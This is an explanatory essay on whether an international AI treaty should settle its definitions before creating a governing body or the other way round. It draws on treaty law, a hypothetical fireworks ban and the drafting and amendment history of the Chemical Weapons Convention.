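# Definitions first or institutions first: how an AI treaty should be sequenced

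## What does a treaty settle when it defines its subject or creates a body?

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. Governments that want one on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have to agree on what it will cover and who will run it, in either order. In a definitions-first approach, they agree on what the treaty covers, and at what limits, before they agree on the body that will run it. In an institutions-first approach, they create a body with a mandate and leave it to settle key terms or limits later.

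Both orders had backers in the autumn of 2026. In September, 22 leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They asked members of the United Nations (UN) to explore an institution that could, among other things, "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", but they did not specify the thresholds. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), he suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. That leans towards definitions first, though oversight would require some kind of institution. The United States is wary of creating one. White House science adviser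 Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) presents his remark alongside that month's competing efforts.

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable level at the time, so the models that qualify change without anyone redrafting the definition. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. A capability threshold is a specified level of ability in a model, usually judged by tests. The argument over sequence depends on treaty terms, which take longer to explain.

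### How states make a treaty and change it

Negotiators first settle a text, which they may adopt by consensus or by vote. Under consensus, any one state's formal objection blocks the decision. Where a conference has not agreed on its own voting rule, the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets a default of two-thirds of the states present and voting.

Adopting a treaty binds no state, and for most treaties with many members, neither does signing it. Once a state has signed, its only duty is not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) explains that the gap between signing and ratifying gives governments time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. To ratify, a state lodges a formal instrument of consent with the treaty's depositary, often the UN Secretary-General, and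 there is generally no deadline.

Even then the treaty may not be in force, because each treaty sets its own conditions for taking effect. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, needed 60 ratifications. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by every state on a named list, which gives each of those states a veto, and thirty years later it is still not in force. The law-of-treaties convention was adopted in May 1969 but did not enter into force until January 1980. Some treaties let states apply them provisionally in the meantime, but a state can normally stop at any time.

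The wait for entry into force matters for sequencing because states cannot use a treaty's amendment clause until the treaty is in force. To change the text sooner, they have to negotiate a further agreement, as they did with the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Industrialised states objected to its provisions on seabed mining, and most of them would have stayed out. The Secretary-General opened informal consultations in 1990, and in July 1994 states adopted a separate agreement on how to implement those provisions. A definition of a frontier model written into a treaty at signature would face the same wait, while the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls every year.

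Amending a treaty that is already in force usually repeats the original process on a smaller scale. A party proposes a change, the treaty's staff circulate it, a meeting of the parties adopts it, and each state then decides whether to accept it. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a manual for drafters, notes that an amendment ordinarily binds only the states that accept it, so different rules can apply to different parties under one treaty. This is a nuisance when the amendment changes a reporting date, but when it changes a definition, the same object can be illegal in one member state and lawful in another. Some treaties are exceptions. An amendment to the UN Charter, for example, binds every member once two-thirds of them have ratified it, including all the permanent members of the Security Council.

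Drafters try to avoid the problem by moving changeable material into an annex or schedule, a list or table attached to the treaty, for which they can write a lighter amendment procedure. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, on greenhouse gas emissions, limited later annexes to lists, forms and other descriptive matter. A change to such an annex took effect after six months for every party that had not refused it in writing. The parties excluded the two original annexes from this procedure. One of them, Annex B, held each country's emissions target, and nobody could change a country's entry without its written consent. States decide how easy an annex is to change, and here they made it hard to change the targets, which cost money to meet.

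Bigger additions come through protocols, which are later treaties that add specific duties under an existing one. Negotiators who plan for protocols from the start write a framework convention, which sets aims, creates bodies and leaves detailed duties to later agreements.

### Four jobs that go by the name of definition

Diplomats who say that a treaty must "define its subject" may have quite different tasks in mind. Suppose, for example, that a group of neighbouring states decides to ban dangerous fireworks because of injuries at New Year.

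Drafters of a ban on dangerous fireworks will want a scope definition, which fixes what the ban covers. They could define a dangerous firework as any device made for display that burns or explodes and can cause lasting injury to a bystander. This definition has the great advantage of covering devices that nobody has invented yet. But it isn't much help to a customs officer inspecting a van full of rockets, since almost any rocket can blind someone.

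Treaty drafters may add a schedule of named products. Customs officers can use it immediately, but manufacturers will respond by selling products that are not on it.

They may also set a numerical threshold, such as 120 decibels, above which a firework is illegal whatever its name. Despite its apparent precision, that limit is close to meaningless on its own, because loudness depends on distance. In the open, sound drops by about six decibels each time the distance doubles, so a banger that measures 120 at 16 metres will measure about 126 at 8 metres and about 114 at 32. If one state's laboratory measures at 8 metres and its neighbour's at 32, the same banger is illegal in the first country and legal in the second, and both governments can claim in good faith to be applying the treaty.

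Parties that have agreed only on a threshold still lack an agreed test for whether something has crossed it. For a noise limit, the test would have to fix the measuring distance, the number of samples, and who picks the samples, which the maker would like to do. These details decide as much as the threshold does, though negotiators tend to treat them as a matter for technicians. A limit on AI would depend even more on the test, because there is no agreed unit for what a model can do, only the results of whichever tests the evaluators chose to run. Noise at least has the decibel, which is defined independently of any particular microphone.

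Training compute thresholds are partly an attempt to avoid this difficulty, since operations can be counted. But the parties would still have to decide which operations to count when a developer trains a model in several stages or builds it on top of an older one.

### Three things that "institution" can mean

The word "institution" is just as loose, and can mean as little as a regular meeting. Most ambitious modern treaties have a conference of the parties, where all member states meet regularly to take decisions under the treaty. How much it can decide depends on its voting rule. Under the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer of 1985, the parties must try for consensus on an amendment, and if they fail, three-quarters of those present and voting can adopt it. Under a strict consensus rule, a single objection would block the same amendment. Even after a three-quarters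 vote adopts the text, states still have to ratify it.

A secretariat is a permanent staff with an office and a budget. Some do little beyond circulating papers and collecting national reports. The secretariat of the Basel Convention, which covers trade in hazardous waste, also helps governments draft laws and inventory their waste. A secretariat is usually called a technical secretariat when its staff are scientists and engineers who run the treaty's technical work and, under some treaties, inspect compliance.

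Other bodies have power over the states that made them, either to inspect them or to change the rules. The nuclear test ban treaty, on paper, gives a modest rule-changing power to its Executive Council, a smaller group of member states. The council examines proposed changes to certain technical parts of the treaty's protocol. If it recommends a change, the change is approved unless a party objects within 90 days, in which case the matter goes to the full conference. No state has to ratify the change. This route is limited to administrative and technical matters, and any other change requires an amendment conference at which no state votes against it.

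The September call asked for an institution that could convene states, enable verification and set standards. Governments could arrange meetings with little more than a mailing list and a conference room. Verification would require inspectors with a right of entry. The effect of the standards would depend heavily on whether they bound states that voted against them, which the call doesn't specify.

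### The fireworks ban, drafted three ways

With these parts separated, the neighbouring states can choose which to settle at signature and which to leave for later. Here are three drafts they might consider.

| | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope definition | Fixed in the text | Fixed in the text | Fixed in the text |
| List of products | Forty, fixed in the text | None at first; a commission writes it | Forty, in an annex that a three-quarters vote can change |
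| Threshold | 120 decibels, in the text | The commission sets it | 120 decibels, in the text |
| Test | Fixed in the text: one banger at a time, at 16 metres | The commission sets it | The technical secretariat writes and revises it |
| Body | A meeting every five years | A commission with inspectors, deciding by three-quarters vote | A yearly meeting and a technical secretariat |

Now a manufacturer brings out a new product that isn't on anybody's list. It has twenty small bangers on one fuse, timed to go off together. Each banger produces 110 decibels, well within the limit, but twenty going off at once are about 13 decibels louder than one, so the bystander is exposed to about 123 decibels.

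Under Draft A it is lawful. The parties can amend the treaty to cover it at their next meeting, but that may be five years away, and the amendment will bind only the states that accept it. In the meantime everyone at least knows what the law is, and the forty listed products have been off the shelves since the treaty came into force.

Under Draft B the commission can ban the new product as soon as three-quarters of its members agree. But until the commission has written its first list and chosen its first number, no particular firework is clearly illegal, and a state with a large fireworks industry has a strong incentive to prolong that period.

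Under Draft C, the new product falls outside the list, and it stays within the 120-decibel limit as long as the secretariat tests bangers one at a time. But the secretariat can revise the test to measure everything on a single fuse together. The product then measures 123 decibels and becomes illegal, although no state has voted and the treaty's limit is still 120. Some governments would think the treaty was working well. An exporting state might reasonably object that this was not the limit it had agreed to, and it would be right to examine who writes the test before signing.

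All three drafts, including Draft B, settle the scope definition at signature, and it is hard to see how they could avoid it. Without the sentence about bystanders, nobody could tell whether the commission may regulate sparklers, matches or shotguns. Draft A still needs somebody to call the meeting. The drafts differ in how many of the remaining parts the states fix before they sign, and which ones.

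Real treaties mix the parts in the same way. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 put definitions first, listing particular ozone-depleting chemicals and setting dates for cutting them. But it had no procedures for dealing with states that broke the rules, only a promise by its parties to approve some later. The parties adopted the detailed version in 1992 at their fourth meeting, in Copenhagen.

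## What are the arguments for each order?

The argument for settling definitions first begins with consent. Before a state ratifies a treaty, its officials should be able to tell from the text what they are giving up. For example, a country that exports fireworks and signs a treaty limiting them to 120 decibels can test its products and count the ones it will lose. If a commission will set the limit later, the country can only guess.

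*The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001), a much-cited political science article, assumes that states design treaties and treaty bodies to serve their own ends. It also assumes that states are cautious, meaning that they prefer a sure result to a gamble worth the same on average.

A definition also gives governments a standard for checking each other's compliance. Inspectors can report that a plant holds twelve tonnes of a chemical when the limit is ten. They can't report much about a duty to take "appropriate measures", because an accused government can answer, perhaps sincerely, that it reads the words differently. Koremenos and colleagues expected states that cannot see what others are doing to give a central body more work, such as collecting and interpreting information. But that body can't identify violations until the treaty defines what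 counts as one.

Another argument for settling definitions first is that governments worry an international agency will waste money and, more seriously, expand its authority over time. An agency that decides what counts as a frontier model also decides which companies it regulates, so it could expand its authority openly. Legislators have a related complaint. If the treaty they ratify contains definitions, they can ask which firms will need a licence and how many inspectors the country must pay for. If it contains only a mandate, they get those answers after ratification, and they never vote on them if the agency's decisions bind members without fresh ratification.

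### Treaties as incomplete contracts

These arguments assume that negotiators can write the definition. Economists call a contract complete when it specifies what happens in every eventuality, and they point out that hardly any real contract does. The parties would have to foresee each case, agree on it, and describe it well enough for a court to recognise it. The same goes for treaties, and the more uncertain the subject, the more time and effort it takes to write terms for every contingency. The drafters of the fireworks ban could have spent another year on their list of forty products and still missed twenty small bangers on one fuse.

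A contract with gaps can work well if the parties know who will decide what it leaves open. In business, the owner of the factory or patent often decides. States have no owner above them, so unless the treaty names a body to decide, each state decides for itself or all of them reopen the text. Reopening it takes a lot of time and effort. It also lets a state hold out for a better deal if the others need its agreement, which economists call hold-up. On this view, the choice between the two orders is about how many gaps to leave at signature and who gets to fill them.

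### Why start with a body?

Supporters of creating institutions first think that states agree more easily before they know who will gain or lose. Koremenos and colleagues offer some theoretical support for this. They argue that uncertainty about what other states are doing often makes cooperation harder, but uncertainty about how the world will turn out can, under certain conditions, make it easier.

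The political scientist James Fearon argued that states bargain harder over an agreement that will bind them for longer, since they will have to live with the result. By that reasoning, they would bargain hardest over a permanent definition. Koremenos built a formal model of one solution, in which states plan from the outset to renegotiate once they have seen who benefits. Such a plan is worth more when states start out very unsure how the gains will be divided, and less when so much else is changing that nobody can isolate the agreement's effects, which could be a serious problem with AI. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 took roughly this approach. For thirty years the parties could change it only unanimously, and after that any one of them could call for renegotiation under majority rule.

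A standing body can also gather information in the meantime. In 2006 the law professors Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester proposed this route for nanotechnology, whose risks nobody could yet measure. Their paper, *A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?*, drew on a briefing that the climate-law scholar Daniel Bodansky wrote in 1999 for the World Health Organization, which was then planning a tobacco treaty. In their account, a framework convention normally states its aims, sets up bodies, defines the area it applies to and creates a procedure for making later rules. So this route also defines the treaty's scope at the start. States take on few duties at this stage apart from research and reporting duties, which can be quite elaborate.

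By joining a framework convention, governments admit that there may be a problem. Their reports and shared research bring them closer to agreement on the facts, which Bodansky called cognitive consensus, and years of meetings may bring them closer on what should be done, which he called normative consensus. Then they write protocols, each of which should take less time and money than a new treaty because the conference, staff and procedure already exist. The first text is deliberately weak to attract reluctant states, in the hope that they will accept more as they learn more. It still places obligations on them, and the Graduate Institute (2021) in Geneva, in slides on a possible pandemic treaty, corrected the misconception that a framework convention binds nobody until its protocols arrive.

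Lynn Bergeson liked the logic of the nanotechnology proposal but questioned its timing. David Rejeski wondered whether competitive pressure and government inaction left any room to negotiate. Brent Blackwelder thought the risks were so great that a moratorium should come before any other regulation. No nanotechnology convention followed.

### Where both arguments run into trouble

Treaties that ask for little can look more successful than they are. Some scholars had found that states mostly comply with their treaties, with little enforcement, and inferred that managing problems works better than punishing them. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept the finding but dispute the inference. They argue that states may comply because the treaty asks for little more than they would have done anyway. They judge a treaty by its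 depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. A framework convention with 190 members and perfect reporting could have almost no depth.

Vague words can also hide a disagreement. Two governments may both accept a duty to control "dangerous AI systems" when one means autonomous weapons and the other means chatbots that talk to children. Each will feel cheated when the conference tries to list the systems covered. A government may also ask for institutions first, and leave the terms vague, because it wants the treaty to demand less of it. When the climate talks began in 1991, the United States called for a framework while European states wanted something more specific and binding, according to *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*.

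The hope that a treaty body will add detail as knowledge improves depends heavily on the voting rule. Koremenos and colleagues expected states that are unsure about the future to want flexible terms, but also a veto, or something close to one, over changes they might dislike. If a treaty gives them both, the body can revise the definition, but any member can block a revision. They expected larger groups to give up individual vetoes, which lead to deadlock, but also to build in less flexibility, because renegotiation is harder with more members. Commodity agreements among forty or so countries came up for renegotiation far less often than monetary agreements among the G7. A worldwide AI treaty would have a great many members, but its subject would need frequent revision.

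The argument for early agreement requires states to know less about AI than they do. Governments know which of them host frontier developers.

Settling definitions first also has drawbacks. A training compute threshold would start going out of date before the treaty entered into force. The states that are powerful at signature also tend to write the definitions. They could set a threshold just above their own companies' models, or choose tests that only their own agencies can run. Early choices are also hard to undo. Japan and Germany have never managed to reverse the 1944–45 decision that kept them out of the permanent seats on the UN Security Council.

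That last example is an equally strong argument against putting institutions first, because it concerns a voting rule, and powerful states write voting rules too. A fixed number restrains a treaty body less if the body also writes the test, as the fireworks secretariat did.

### The case for a framework convention on AI

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by the legal scholars Villalobos and Maas, makes the fullest argument for applying the framework method to AI. It compares a single framework convention, with protocols to follow, against separate treaties on separate issues. Villalobos and Maas do not mean the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, which has "framework" in its title but makes exceptions for private actors and national security.

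Supporters of a framework convention worry mainly that, without one, rival blocs would write separate treaties. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety rules mild enough to protect their lead. China might then bring countries that felt shut out into a different treaty, with strict duties to reduce risk and share AI's benefits. A framework convention could include both groups by stating shared duties loosely and leaving the detail to protocols, such as one on safety and model evaluation.

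Supporters of putting institutions first also appeal to the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge. Early in a technology's life, governments can still steer it but don't know what it will do, and by the time they know, it is hard to steer. States that rush a detailed treaty risk locking in early mistakes for decades, because they rarely manage to amend treaties with many members. Writing the detail later keeps their options open.

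Villalobos and Maas concede that some governments would treat the convention's minimum duties as all they ever had to do, and that others would ratify the convention but refuse the protocols. The arrangement might also give the impression that AI was under international regulation and crowd out something better. Protocols are also slow. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force eleven years after the climate convention, and the first biodiversity protocol ten years after the biodiversity convention, though the ozone protocol took only four months. Villalobos and Maas repeat the lawyer Nele Matz-Lück's point that states often resort to a framework because they are deadlocked, in which case the protocols will be hard to agree on as well. Ten years would be a long wait for AI, given that ChatGPT came out less than four years before the leaders' call of September 2026.

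For these reasons they recommend a hybrid. States would write detailed duties wherever they already agree, list the protocols they must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and set up basic verification at once for the conference of the parties to develop. Access to markets or to AI's benefits would depend on compliance. The weakness of this plan is that states may not agree on enough, even if deadlines get them to negotiate. As evidence of common ground they cite UN resolutions in which states say that AI should be "safe, secure, and trustworthy", but governments can endorse that phrase while disagreeing about every model it might apply to. They also suggest banning highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods, which would require states to agree on a test of planning.

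### Negotiating both together

The hybrid belongs to a third position, that negotiators should settle the definitions and the body in one bargain, because each affects what states will accept in the other. A government that would otherwise refuse to let a majority redefine "frontier model" might agree if dissenters could opt out. Another might accept a strict threshold today if a body it trusts could raise it later. Negotiators who settle one subject before discussing the other lose the chance to make these trades.

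Koremenos and colleagues explain that linking issues generally helps when states care about them to different degrees, because each can concede on the issues it cares less about. But they add that a bigger package takes more bargaining, creates more opportunities for hold-up, and can collapse entirely when one part fails. The Graduate Institute noted that protocols take a long time to negotiate and bring into force unless states negotiate them alongside the convention, so a bigger package may save time later.

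Even a treaty that settles everything must wait for ratification, but the treaty body can start work before then. Chayes, Skolnikoff and Victor (1992), in *A Prompt Start*, a report from a conference in January of that year, expected the climate convention to take months and probably years to come into force after signature, and wanted work on its institutions to begin immediately. The body for an AI treaty could use the same interval to develop the tests on which the treaty's thresholds would depend.

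### Four questions to put to each treaty

The historical record can't cleanly settle which order works better. States choose an order to suit the problem they face, so a framework convention may do badly because its members disagreed too much to sign anything firmer. Order may also explain less of a treaty's success than its advocates hope. *The Durban Platform* (Bodansky 2012) reviews two decades of climate talks and concludes that governments had tried both "top down" and "bottom up" approaches, and that neither had brought enough participation or ambition. Cases are still worth comparing if we ask the same questions of each and draw the answers from texts and records.

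1. What did the states fix at signature? The scope, lists, thresholds and tests need separate answers.
2. What did they defer? Often a clause tells the parties to decide something at a later meeting, but silence counts too.
3. Who could change it? The answer includes the voting rule, any right to opt out, and whether a change needed fresh ratification.
4. What happened? Dates and membership are the easy part. It is harder to find out whether the parties ever used their power to change the terms, and whether any state did something it would not otherwise have done.

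The 1989 Basel Convention, for example, set detailed duties on moving hazardous waste but left liability for damage to a later protocol, which would bind only the states that ratified it. States adopted that protocol in 1999, but by 2024 too few had ratified it for it to take effect.

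## How does the chemical weapons ban cover chemicals that did not exist when it was signed?

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, whether something is a chemical weapon depends mainly on what its owners intend to do with it. If somebody invents a new poison next year in order to kill people, it will count as a chemical weapon without any amendment to the treaty. The convention also lists particular chemicals, but these lists mostly determine what governments must declare and where inspectors go. The same treaty created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which employs the inspectors.

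The convention's definition has lasted more than thirty years, but the negotiating record only partly supports treating it as a case for settling definitions first.

### From the Geneva Protocol to an inspectorate

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did not define the weapons it covered or create a body to oversee the ban. It banned the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", and of biological weapons, but states could go on making and storing both. Some 40 states joined with reservations, many of which let them retaliate in kind, according to Bernauer's guide to the later talks, *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990).

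They also disagreed about what the words meant. The English text covered "other" gases and the French text "similar" ones, so it was unclear whether tear gas was included. Britain raised the problem in 1930. The United States later used tear gas and herbicides on a large scale in Vietnam and said that neither was a chemical weapon. In 1969 the UN General Assembly adopted a definition wide enough to include both, by 80 votes to 3, but the United States voted against it and most Western states abstained. No body had the authority to settle the matter, and governments were still arguing about it in 1992.

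Negotiators in Geneva took up a full ban on chemical weapons in the late 1960s. Their early drafts differed in sequence as well as substance. In 1972 the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a broad ban with almost no international checking. Japan's 1974 draft would have started with the chemicals for which states could already verify a ban, added others as inspection methods improved, and set up an international agency from the beginning. Britain's 1976 draft had a committee to oversee verification but, as Bernauer points out, no clear definition of a chemical weapon.

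In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union reported that they had agreed on a comprehensive treaty rather than a narrower one. They would identify the banned chemicals by purpose, with toxicity measurements as a supplement. That approach became the core of the later definition.

The inspectorate took longer, because the Soviet Union would not accept compulsory inspections. It gave way in stages, first on the destruction of stockpiles in 1982 and finally, in August 1987, on short-notice inspections that the inspected state could not refuse. Delegates worked on the inspectorate in the meantime. The Committee on Disarmament (1983), the negotiating forum, listed both definitions and a consultative committee among the subjects under discussion. A draft article on the committee, the UN's *Article 8* (1985), ran to three pages. In 1987 Canada's *Systems study international verification organisation*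 was an attempt to work out what skills and how many staff an inspectorate would need. By the end of 1989 the draft had the OPCW's three main organs and a twenty-page protocol on inspections, but no agreement on who would pay.

The definitions weren't finished either. Delegates still disagreed about herbicides, tear gas, toxins (poisons that living things produce) and binary weapons (in which two less poisonous chemicals mix in flight to make a deadly one). In June 1992 the chairman of the talks reported in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992) that delegates had settled the last definitions only in the closing phase, and had come near to consensus on tear gas only in the last week. They had still not fully agreed on the composition of the Executive Council, the smaller group of states that would supervise the OPCW from day to day.

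"Definitions first" is a fair label for the central idea, which the two superpowers accepted eight years before Moscow's change of mind made a strong inspectorate possible, but not for the treaty itself. States completed the definition and the institution within weeks of each other, and the chairman presented them as parts of a single package. This was the third position discussed earlier, with both in one bargain. Nobody seems to have planned the sequence. In the thesis *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, Moss (2001) credits political change in the Soviet Union more than any general wish for compromise.

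The Conference on Disarmament (1992) sent the General Assembly the draft convention together with a text setting up a Preparatory Commission. Governments signed the convention in January 1993. Over the next four years, while states were ratifying it, the commission worked on budgets, equipment and inspector training. The treaty took effect on 29 April 1997, 180 days after Hungary became the 65th state to ratify.

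### What makes a chemical a weapon

Article II of the treaty defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its action on life processes, regardless of where it comes from or how it is made. Toxic chemicals, and the ingredients for making them, are chemical weapons unless their owner intends them for a purpose that the treaty allows. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

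The treaty allows four groups of purposes: peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that don't depend on a chemical's toxicity, such as rocket fuel; and law enforcement. Law enforcement has caused most of the trouble.

Because governments can lie about their intentions, Article II also requires the types and quantities of a chemical to be consistent with the allowed purpose. A waterworks can hold tonnes of chlorine, but an infantry brigade would struggle to justify putting the same gas in shells. Chlorine, the first gas that armies used on a large scale in the First World War, is not on any of the treaty's lists.

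For years the draft definition also included toxicity thresholds, which sorted chemicals into classes by the dose that kills half of a group of test animals. Laboratories measured toxicity in different ways, so delegates had to write a standard procedure. Even then, they thought they might have to move the threshold for the highest class after testing sulphur mustard, the blistering agent of the First World War, to make sure it was included. The final Article II has no toxicity figure. A threshold that might have put sulphur mustard in the wrong class was a poor basis for a ban, and delegates had found that lists of chemicals could serve much of the same purpose.

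The purpose test would be harder to apply in an AI treaty. A health ministry can estimate how many kilograms of a drug its hospitals need, so an extra tonne is suspicious. But one copy of a general-purpose model can help both a chemistry student and a weapons designer, so an inspector would learn very little about the owner's intentions by counting copies.

### What the three schedules are for

The lists are three schedules in the convention's Annex on Chemicals. According to *Fundamental Provisions*, a summary from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), negotiators selected the chemicals based on their toxicity, history of use in war and commercial value. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents, mustard gas and other substances with little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial use, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry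 makes in large amounts.

The rules get looser from Schedule 1 to Schedule 3. A member state may hold no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals together, and only for research, medicine or protection. A government has to declare a plant that makes a Schedule 3 chemical only if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year. The rules also cover large plants that make organic chemicals on no schedule, because somebody could convert them to make weapons.

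So the treaty has one definition for deciding what is illegal and a much more precise one for deciding what to check. Negotiators could leave the first broad because customs officers and factory managers would work from the second. The fireworks ban also had a general definition and an annex of forty products, but it allowed any firework missing from the annex, whereas a chemical missing from the treaty's schedules can still be a weapon.

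Some of the schedule entries also cover chemicals that do not yet exist. The entry for sarin, a nerve agent, covers a family of molecules defined by their structure, including many that nobody has ever made. Bernauer records that delegates saw the appeal of this method but also recognized that chemists can always invent something outside the family.

### One compound, made twice

Suppose chemists at a member state's defence laboratory make a new nerve poison. It is not on any schedule or in any listed family of chemicals. The army loads 40 kilograms of it into shells.

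The compound can kill, so it is a toxic chemical. None of the four allowed purposes covers shelling people with poison, so the compound and the shells are both chemical weapons. The state has already broken the treaty, which bans even developing such weapons, and it must declare and destroy them. It must also declare the workshop that fills the shells, which counts as a chemical weapons production facility. The laboratory that made the poison might not count as one, because Article II exempts facilities that can make less than a tonne a year.

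But routine inspection is unlikely to find any of this. For an unlisted chemical that contains phosphorus, as most nerve agents do, the threshold for declaration is 30 tonnes a year from a single plant, far more than 40 kilograms. Another member could demand a challenge inspection, which lets inspectors go to any site at short notice, but no state did so in the treaty's first 28 years. The world would more probably learn of the poison from a defector or a victim.

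Ten years later a drug company discovers that a tiny dose of the same compound relieves a muscle disease. It makes two kilograms a year, about what hospitals order. Because the purpose is medical and the quantity fits that purpose, the compound in its warehouse is not a chemical weapon, even though the army put the same compound in shells. If the company had three tonnes and no buyers, other members would have good reason to ask questions. The army cannot sell its old stock to the company, because delegates agreed in 1987 that owners must destroy their chemical weapons and may not divert the contents to peaceful use.

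Suppose the members now add the compound to Schedule 1. The medicine stays legal, but it counts towards the one-tonne limit, and the company can export it only to other members, normally after 30 days' notice. Such rules can hinder ordinary work. Laboratories need tiny amounts of saxitoxin, a Schedule 1 poison, to test shellfish, and in 1999 members had to relax the notice rule for medical and diagnostic shipments of five milligrams or less.

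### Changing the schedules

*Article XV Amendments* makes the definition of a chemical weapon hard to change and the schedules of chemicals fairly easy to change. To amend the definition, which is in Article II, a third of the members must first support holding a special conference. There, a majority of all members must vote in favour and none against. The change takes effect for everyone only after every state that voted for it has ratified it.

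Changes to the schedules follow a simplified procedure and do not need ratification. If no member objects, the process should take about a year. A single objection sends the proposal to the conference of all members, which can decide by a two-thirds vote if it fails to reach consensus. The simplified procedure does not cover some parts of the other annexes, including the rules on challenge inspections.

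On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed from the 1970s. The OPCW sent samples to some of its designated laboratories, which confirmed Britain's finding. These laboratories are independent and must pass regular proficiency tests to keep their status, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). The Skripals survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after her partner found a perfume bottle that contained the poison.

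The substance was not on any of the treaty's schedules. It was still a chemical weapon, because whoever made it intended it to kill, and no state claimed it was for anything else. Russia denied involvement in the attack. The gap was in verification, since no government had a specific duty to declare small amounts of the substance.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents to Schedule 1. The table compares the time limits with the actual dates. The first two actual dates come from the decision as published by the Government of Canada (2021).

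| Step | Time limit | The Novichok change |
|---|---|---|
| Members propose a change | None | 16 October 2018 |
| Director-General evaluates it | 60 days after receiving it | 14 December 2018 |
| Executive Council recommends for or against | 90 days after receipt | 14 January 2019, in favour |
| Members may object | 90 days after the recommendation | Russia objected |
| Conference decides, if anyone objected | Its next session | 27 November 2019, by consensus |
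| Change takes effect | 180 days after notification | 7 June 2020 |

Russia had meanwhile proposed its own additions, and the conference adopted a revised version on the same day. The process took 600 days from first proposal to legal effect, and would have taken about 360 without the objection. That is quick for a treaty with 193 members but slow compared with the pace at which frontier models change. Other treaties have faster procedures, which a later section compares.

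Procedure was probably the smaller cause of delay, though, since members had a one-year procedure and left it unused for a decade. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked on the Soviet programme, spoke about it publicly in 1992 and published chemical structures in 2008. In 2013 the OPCW's scientific advisers said they had too little information to comment on whether Novichoks existed. Governments that knew more had reasons to stay quiet, one being that adding a chemical to the schedules reveals what to make.

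On 20 August 2020, 74 days after the update took effect, the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight in Siberia. The OPCW found that the poison in his blood closely resembled the newly listed agents but was not on the schedules. The treaty's purpose-based definition still covered it, which is the best argument for defining chemical weapons by purpose.

### The quarrel over law enforcement

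Article II lists "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes" among the allowed purposes. Negotiators wanted to let police keep tear gas but stop armies from using it as a method of warfare. The chairman's 1992 note warned that a new generation of "non-lethal" weapons could otherwise create a grey area in which nobody could tell them from real chemical weapons. Article II defines a riot control agent as an unscheduled chemical whose irritating or disabling effects wear off soon after exposure ends.

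In October 2002 armed Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in a gas containing derivatives of fentanyl, a powerful anaesthetic, and more than 120 hostages died, nearly all of them from the gas. Some governments and lawyers thought this could count as law enforcement under the treaty, which permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control". The word "including" suggests that riot control is only one example, so the police might also be allowed to use stronger chemicals. Others pointed to the condition that the types and quantities of chemicals must be consistent with the permitted purpose. An anaesthetist adjusts the dose for each patient, which nobody can do for a theatre full of people, and a police force with sprays and munitions for such drugs would have something very like a chemical arsenal.

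After almost two decades of argument, the members' conference decided on 1 December 2021, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that using aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a purpose the treaty allows. Russia voted against. The decision is an "understanding" of the existing text, so it needed no ratification. An amendment to Article II would have failed, because a single negative vote is enough to block one.

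When a definition depends on purpose, somebody has to rule on disputed purposes. Here the conference did so, but it took nineteen years and the decision covers only aerosols. Ten governments rejected it, and they can argue that a majority has no power to tell them what they agreed to in 1993. Signatories who expected a fixed definition had also accepted a body that would interpret it.

### The same kind of definition, without inspectors

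The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 similarly bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so it covers microbes that nobody has yet discovered or engineered. The Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (1998) describes both it and the chemical weapons ban as based on the general purpose criterion. But the biological convention has no inspectorate. A state that suspects another of cheating can consult that state or complain to the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto.

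In 1969 the United States gave up its biological weapons, and Britain proposed banning them in a separate treaty from chemical weapons, so that the easier agreement could be reached first. Both governments argued that strict verification was unnecessary because biological weapons were too unpredictable to be of much military use, so a country that secretly broke the treaty would gain little. The Soviet bloc wanted a single treaty covering both kinds of weapon, but accepted the split in March 1971. Bernauer is sceptical of the verification argument, and observes that armed forces valued chemical weapons and were reluctant to lose them.

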